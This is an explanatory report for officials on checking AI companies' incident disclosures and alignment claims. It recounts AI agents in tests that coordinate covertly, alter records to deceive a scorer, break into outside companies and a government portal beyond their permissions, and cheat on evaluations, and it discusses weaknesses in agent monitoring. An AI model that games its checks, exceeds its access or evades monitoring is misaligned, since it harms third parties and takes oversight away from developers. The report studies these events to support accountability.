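A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), dated 9 September, raises a more serious charge. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. According to the letter, the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about this activity by June and cut off the agents' access. If so, OpenAI's July account left out a closely related incident the company already knew about, which would be selective disclosure and not just slow investigation. The letter also repeats a quotation in *Time* magazine from an unnamed OpenAI employee, who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while"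 inside the company. Neither the suggestion nor the quotation proves the charge, and Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it had found out.

### What officials got when they asked

Officials began asking OpenAI for more information within two weeks of its disclosure. On 3 August, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing and asked why OpenAI had not identified the activity sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Attorneys general from several states, including Iowa, sent a letter the next day (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

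Representative Casar's office published a letter calling OpenAI's reply of 31 August "insufficient" because the company had not released the agents' logs despite his request. OpenAI had referred him to its conference presentation, a blog post and the published reports, so he received little that was not already public.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on 9 September, in a letter with 16 questions to be answered by 1 October (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the main model in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The model was involved in 95% of the attack activity, and the outside investigators could not query it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

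OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, replied that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", as quoted in Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report ran to 37 pages, so calling it detailed is fair. But the statement did not address the redactions. OpenAI might have good reasons for them, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping attack methods from being copied, and it could explain those reasons to a Senate subcommittee in private.

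Hawley also wrote that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. Staff saw unauthorised activity and decided on 27 June to keep the test running, which supports this claim. But that decision does not show that OpenAI knew its agents were attacking another company, and OpenAI's timeline indicates that it did not find out until 20 July.

At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged the government and companies to share more about incidents with the public. Several senators agreed, but they did not settle on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. On the same day, California's attorney general announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI. Unlike a senator's letter, a subpoena legally requires a response.

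### Other late disclosures

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. This was before both the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's reassurance in late July. OpenAI reported the access to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. An Australian inquiry has since held a hearing in Sydney.

The most important fact in the Australian case is when OpenAI found out. If its review found the access in early September, the company reported it promptly and the fault lay in its monitoring. If staff knew in June, the company left a government uninformed about its own system for almost three months.

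Anthropic found three break-ins by its Claude models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the misconfigured tests went back to April, so some of the activity may have gone undisclosed for more than three months. Anthropic announced the break-ins nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It deserves credit for searching its records and publishing the results, but the need for a search suggests that its monitoring missed the break-ins when they happened.

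Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. Google made the disclosure only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is more worrying than the four-month delay alone, because Google might never have told the public otherwise. Meta had disclosed in August that its model hacked another company during a test that an outside security firm ran.

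### Warnings that came true

Most of the companies' statements that have held up well were warnings. In its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and added in a footnote that models might eventually be able to "detect and undermine supervision during training". Three years later, OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions to fool an automated scorer. The agents were not superintelligent and were being tested, not trained, but this was the kind of behaviour the footnote had described.

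Amodei told senators in 2023 that developers would at some point test a model and wrongly conclude that it was safe. Anthropic's blackmail experiments, published a year before the attack, had also shown agents from several companies disobeying instructions in order to achieve a goal. These warnings were general, which made them more likely to come true than a target with a date, and none described hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board. But they were right about the kind of problem, whereas OpenAI, in its four-year plan, greatly underestimated how hard it would be to solve.

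A company can also be right about a risk and still fail to prepare for it. OpenAI had warned since 2023 that AI systems could undermine supervision. Yet its staff saw agents using the unauthorised message board in May 2026 and let testing continue in June. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable". Senator Blumenthal's office noted the disclosure, and Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released the model anyway.

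## What do independent evaluators add, and what limits them?

Outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after the company published it. Officials could not have done this, because the evidence was on OpenAI's computers. Independent evaluators can sometimes get access to such evidence, but they differ in how much they see, who pays them and what they may publish.

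| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | Freedom to publish | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Released models, and unreleased ones if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Depends on the government and its agreements with developers | How a model behaves in tests its developer did not control |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Anything from released models to internal data and staff, by agreement | Donors, in METR's case | From a broad summary to a nearly complete report | Whether a company's internal evidence supports its claims |
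| Academics | Published research, and models with downloadable weights | Universities, grants and sometimes companies | High | Whether a published method works on models they can open up |
| Rating organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute | Public documents and survey answers | Donors | High | How companies' policies and disclosures compare |
| Former employees | Whatever they saw before leaving | Usually nobody, though some still own company shares | Confidentiality agreements may limit it | What happened inside a company at a particular time |

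### What outsiders have found

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, illustrates what access adds. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR's researchers held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

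METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the figure was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which nobody outside Anthropic could have tested.

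METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An official with only the public version could not have known this.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result probably doesn't reflect what they hoped to find.

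The estimate relies heavily on an index that Anthropic designed, and because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, it may exaggerate real progress. The estimate also measures Claude's capability, not whether Claude is aligned. It is relevant to alignment because it suggests that researchers may have less time to solve the problem than Anthropic's public report implied.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and, more importantly, had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, METR no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence but repeated the criticism about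 acceleration. By November, METR was reporting a large speed-up that came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much shorter. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that one agent issued roughly 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group.

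The investigators read the agents' messages to one another and their reasoning, found a long collective effort to deceive the test's scorer, and corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI's technical report, released the same day, covered the two months of activity in less depth, while METR and Redwood concentrated on the week of the attack, so an official would need both accounts.

The investigators had neither the time nor the scope to trace the behaviour fully to its causes in training. METR has since called for independent investigations into which training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

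Companies often describe incidents one by one, but government testers have produced data from which a rate can be calculated. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions was probably between 4% and 15%. This rate cannot be applied to ordinary use, where models have different tasks and permissions.

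### Grades from the outside

Rating organisations can compare many companies at once because they don't need to go inside any of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their scores. These are some of the grades:

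| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The existential safety grade is the most relevant to alignment because it covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring and its safety research. Anthropic did much better on sharing information than on existential safety. A company can therefore be a comparatively good source of documents about alignment without having a convincing plan for achieving it.

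The section on information sharing and public messaging has ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the rules it gives its models, reports serious incidents, discusses extreme risks and supports safety regulation. The reviewers found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The companies' record on state bills is consistent with this conclusion. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and the endorsement of a slowdown by leaders of the same companies. The finding therefore does not cover the more alarmed messages of that autumn.

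The index depends on what companies choose to reveal. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Those five took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The information-sharing grade therefore partly measures cooperation with the institute and agreement with its views.

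Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that came last, objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Officials can reasonably use the index to see what each company has published, but not to judge whether one company's model is better aligned than another's, because the reviewers did not examine the models' internal test records.

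### What former employees can add

Former employees know some of what companies leave out of their documents. On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked in or helped govern AI companies testified under oath to the Senate subcommittee that had heard from Altman and Amodei the year before. Senator Blumenthal recalled at the hearing that Altman had once assured him in his office that there would be safeguards against the dangers (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

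William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, could compare such assurances with what he had seen. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders described a specific failure that OpenAI could confirm or deny from its records, while an outside expert could have warned that theft was possible.

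He also said that researchers on the Superalignment team "had to figure out as we went along" how to supervise systems that might manipulate people or hide misbehaviour. Speaking under oath and under his own name, he supported part of what *Fortune*'s anonymous sources had said about the team's shortage of resources.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that many people treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while people inside leading companies thought they might build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within three. She also responded to the companies' argument that the science was too immature for regulation, saying that if nobody yet has good methods for making these systems safe, the companies don't have them either.

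Insiders' accounts have limits too. Saunders had left seven months before the hearing, so he could not say whether OpenAI had since fixed its security. Toner had served on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023, so OpenAI could fairly argue that she was not neutral. Their forecasts also deserve no special weight just for coming from insiders. Saunders thought AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, but others with similar experience might disagree.

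Both witnesses asked for more outside testing or auditing. Saunders also wanted whistleblowers to have legal protection and a clear point of contact in government, which would let officials hear about a problem while an employee could still check the facts.

### Consent, money and small circles

Most outside evaluation of leading models happens because a developer allows it. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations and marks 19 of them as involving a company. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model weights anyone can download. All of METR's assessments of American companies' closed models depended on cooperation that the companies could have refused.

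A company that controls evaluators' access can also decide what they investigate. OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. As a result, the investigators could say less about the earlier warning signs, which were the most embarrassing part for OpenAI's management.

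Evaluators sometimes have to take a developer's word for facts they need. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) acknowledges that when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Relying on those answers was sensible, since METR could not inspect everything itself, but part of the independent assessment therefore rested on the company's own statements.

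METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for assessments. Developers do give it model access and free usage, which it also needs for other research. A company could withdraw these after a critical report, though METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that this possibility has not deterred it.

Other arrangements tie evaluators more closely to the companies they assess. In early October, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Companies normally pay their financial auditors, but an auditor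 that also does other business with a company has more to lose by reporting bad news.

The same experts also move between companies, evaluators and governments. Toner served on OpenAI's board while working full-time at a university research centre. Christiano went from a US government agency to the OpenAI Foundation's board. David Krueger, who helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute. This experience makes them better evaluators, and few people have it. But experts who know one another and hope to work together again may be slower to criticise and may share blind spots. Companies also worry that an evaluator's staff could take company secrets to a rival.

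### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators with almost as much access as an employee, which should overcome some of these limits. The two companies have agreed to considerably different terms with evaluators.

| Arrangement | Access | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, a pilot in July and August 2026 | One researcher from each, escorted and using OpenAI's devices | A broad summary, with no right to disclose what OpenAI removed |
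| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools | METR's own findings; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
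| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Even in the restricted pilot, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, so the public summary leaves out most of the evidence an official would need to judge how serious the weaknesses were.

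Anthropic's October agreement with METR protects publication much more strongly. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's assessments. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Anthropic has two lower levels of access for other evaluators, and those at the lowest level need its permission to publish.

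These terms do not apply to METR's November study, which the two organisations had arranged earlier. Anthropic heavily redacted that study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but it applies less to a government that could read the full report in confidence.

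OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company, on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff, and none is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety policies. METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

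OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, since those commitments require less than Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left the company, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

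Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to alignment. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evaluation awareness limits outside testers as much as developers, because a model may recognise a test whoever runs it. Examining records of training and internal use partly avoids this problem, because they include what models did while helping staff with real work.

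Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Officials reading the reports should therefore note any refusals as well as the conclusions.

Evaluators who are given access may still lack the time to use it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its scheme to the way regulators station inspectors in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of inspectors, backed by decades of practice. Six people can still find important problems, but if they report none, readers need to know how much they examined.

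### When evaluators get it wrong

The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to sift their evidence. They did not notice it lying but were "not confident" that they would have detected a lie, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. This problem affects counts of messages less than judgements about why the agents acted as they did.

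METR's best-known research has also attracted criticism. It measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, where length is the time the tasks take people. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR had acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work, for instance because a computer can score all of them. Officials who have seen the graph in a briefing may not have heard Witkin's objections or METR's caveat.

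An evaluator's mistake can cause harm. Irregular, an outside security company, took part in misconfigured tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Such a test can let a model out of its simulation and into real systems, as happened with Claude models in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. A developer that hires an outside tester still needs to check that the test is safe to run, and an incident report should name the organisation that set up the test.

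### From invitations to legal duties

Some states are moving towards audits that do not depend on a company's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 sets audit requirements for AI developers, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. Amodei's proposal for mandatory national testing would let government agencies license outside organisations to run the tests.

A legal duty would prevent a developer from refusing an audit or ending one that was going badly. It would not by itself determine who chooses the auditor, what records the auditor can see or how much the public learns. A registry could help make audits more independent if it excluded auditors that have other significant business with the developer. The evaluators' open letter recommended this exclusion for embedded work.

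## How can an official test a company's claim about alignment?

A legislative aide with an hour to spare and no technical training can't rerun a company's experiment, but can learn a good deal about how well the evidence supports the claim. These seven steps mostly involve looking for particular facts in the company's own paper:

1. Copy out the claim exactly, with its qualifications.
2. Decide whether it concerns behaviour in tests, a training method that reduces a fault, an explanation of part of a model, or a solution for more capable systems.
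3. Find the model, the test and the baseline (the score before the company changed anything).
4. Find out who chose the test and what result would have counted as failure.
5. Look for results that the company excluded or did not publish.
6. Check whether anyone independent has repeated the work.
7. Write down what else must be true for the claim to support the policy under discussion.

American federal courts ask similar questions about expert evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges consider whether anyone can test the expert's method, how often it goes wrong, whether it has passed peer review and whether other experts accept it. The last step is closer to a safety case, a document in which engineers argue that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

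### The claim and the tests behind it

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a good paper to practise on. It reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other AI models. An aide copying out the claim should look for the latest version, because the wording changed. The authors later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "reliably", and added "largely" to the abstract's claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities.

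The claim is about training methods that reduce particular faults and whether AI can discover such methods. It is not a claim to have solved alignment for more capable systems, though someone who saw only the original title could easily think so.

Four AI agents first surveyed the research on a fault. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared each result and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

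Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers had studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly have, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each fault, they picked a freely downloadable model that had plenty of room to improve. That is sensible when testing a repair, but the results therefore describe small models with an obvious fault, not the products that companies sell.

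They scored each method on three to five tests by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

A model that improved from 0.5 to 0.8 would close 60% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the test results, which penalises uneven performance. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that made no improvement on one test would score zero.

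The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). They also improved results for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An aide should check whether a second kind of test gives a similar result. Chen and colleagues also ran audits in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 79% of the gap on the original tests and lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to 1. For deception, it closed 82% of the gap on the tests but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, 28% of the way to 1. The audit is a harsher measure, but an official told only the 82% figure would think the deception problem was nearly solved.

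The authors chose the tests themselves and explained how they chose, though other researchers had created most of the tests. When they let agents train against a single prompt injection test, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. This is good evidence that their checks can expose a method that has only learned one test. However, they set no minimum improvement for counting a fault as mitigated, so improvements of 26% and 96% both count as successes.

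### What the headline numbers leave out

*Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's post about the paper, states that the agents found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". In an appendix to the paper, Chen and colleagues report that the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The fixes still passed the capability check because it used so few test questions that it could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

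Any one of these drops could be chance. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten results would be falls only about once in 1,000 times. The results are not fully independent, since the ten cases used five models and the same 200 questions, but a real decline in ability is still the most likely explanation. The authors acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

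Each headline figure is also the best of many attempts, about 150 for a typical fault. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success, much like running five tests and publishing only the one that passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and report the number of attempts, so readers can take it into account.

Excluded results can be informative too. The researchers threw out 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, most of them cases in which an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did the cheating and also confirmed which attempts were cheating, so the true number could be higher. In a week-long run on a larger model, the researchers rejected the agents' highest-scoring method because it made the model refuse harmless requests, although it closed far more of the gap than the best method they accepted. A company that didn't check for such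 refusals could have announced a much bigger safety gain.

The comparison between the agents and people needs the most care. Twenty-eight safety researchers, paid $150 an hour, spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, so neither Anthropic nor the paper treats this as a direct comparison.

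Even so, a chart in the post shows automated researchers closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The paper's chart puts two of those ideas at 51% and 68%. Those two alone would bring the average of six to almost 20%, so the other four must have added very little. Comparing the agents' best result with the best human idea gives the agents a much smaller lead.

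The paper also puts the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that this figure excludes the cost of the chips used for training, so it can't be compared directly with the researchers' pay.

Outsiders can repeat much of the work, because the code is public and anyone can download the models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an AI agent could reduce sycophancy and other faults. This makes the new result more believable, but *A3* came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, so it isn't independent confirmation.

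Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment most relevant to its products. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It had an advantage because it had chosen its method using the same audit. Anthropic also wrote that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's normal alignment training. That training has to deal with many more problems than these ten, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much of it an agent could replace.

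### From the result to a policy

A legislator might cite the paper as a reason not to slow AI development, because automated research will let safety keep up. That argument also assumes that someone will have a good test for each serious fault before it does harm, and that the improvements survive later training. Chen and colleagues did not test the second assumption, and they list faults too new or rare to have a test as a problem for their approach. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German trade article, similarly argues that doing well in ten defined areas does not prove a system is robust outside them.

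The legislator would also have to assume that people can tell when automated research has gone wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that where research is hard to check, AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided hard-to-check research by choosing faults that existing tests can measure, so their success is weak evidence about it.

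The paper gives much better support to a proposal to publicly fund new alignment tests. If agents can quickly reduce faults that have good tests, a good test for another fault becomes more valuable. This holds even if agents can't do the rest of alignment research.

### Two summaries of the same paper

An official could fairly write in a briefing note, "Researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley report that AI agents found training methods that reduced ten known faults in small AI models, as measured by existing tests, though the models probably became somewhat worse at following instructions."

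This claim goes too far: "Anthropic has proved that AI can reliably fix alignment failures without making models less capable, and can do it better and more cheaply than human experts."

| Overreaching | Fair | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "has proved" | "report" | The company ran the study, and outsiders can't repeat the part on Claude |
| "reliably fix" | "reduced" | The best methods left between 4% and 74% of the gap open |
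| "alignment failures" | "ten known faults in small AI models, as measured by existing tests" | The study does not cover faults without a test |
| "without making models less capable" | "probably became somewhat worse at following instructions" | Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases |
| "better and more cheaply than human experts" | Left out | The people could not revise their ideas, and the $4 excludes chips |

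If the note has room for a second sentence, it should mention that the improvements carried over to unfamiliar tests and larger models, which is the strongest evidence in the paper's favour.

News reports on Anthropic's study differed in whether they explained its limits. The Indian Express's *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* repeated Anthropic's claim that the agents had improved every result without degrading overall performance, and called the findings a possible step towards recursive self-improvement. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* explained that the results came from a limited set of tests and that the comparison with people was not direct. The claim about overall performance was wrong, but it came from Anthropic's own post, so a reporter who trusted the post would have repeated the error.

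### Five questions for a witness

Perjury law rarely applies to opinions, so it is better to ask a witness for a number, a name or an event than for an assessment of progress. The answers below are invented, though the figures in the first row come from the paper.

| Question | An answer that informs | An answer that evades |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did you test, and how did it score before and after? | "A small open model called Gemma. Its deception score in our audit went from 7.5 to 5.7, where 1 is best." | "Our latest models are the most honest we have ever built." |
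| Who chose the test, and what result would you have called a failure? | "We did. No gain on the hidden test would have been a failure, but we set no minimum improvement." | "We use the leading tests in the field." |
| How many methods did you try, and which results did you leave out? | "About 150. I can send the committee every score, including the ones we rejected." | "We publish more safety research than almost anyone." |
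| Who has repeated this without your money or your staff? | "Nobody that I know of, and outsiders can't get the model we used in the last experiment." | "We work closely with the research community." |
| Which serious faults can you not yet test for? | "We have a list of four, and I can give it to your staff in confidence." | "Safety is a journey, and we are always learning." |

A senator might let the evasive answers pass because they could all be true. A witness who doesn't know a figure can promise to send it in writing, and the aide should note the promise and follow up. If an answer is confidential, the witness can offer it privately.

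### When the company withholds the evidence

The procedure worked well on this paper because the paper reported so much. If Anthropic had released only its post, an aide would have read "without degrading capabilities" and had no way to discover that the models got worse at following instructions. The aide could have noticed that the post gave no capability scores and asked for them, but only the company, or an outside evaluator with access to its records, could have provided them.

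A claim can also pass every step and still be wrong, because an aide reading a paper cannot detect invented data or a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Officials should be careful not to judge companies just by counting the flaws they find, because that would favour the company that had disclosed the least. Most of the criticisms of this paper come from its own appendix and limitations section. A company that publishes only a confident paragraph gives officials much less to criticise.
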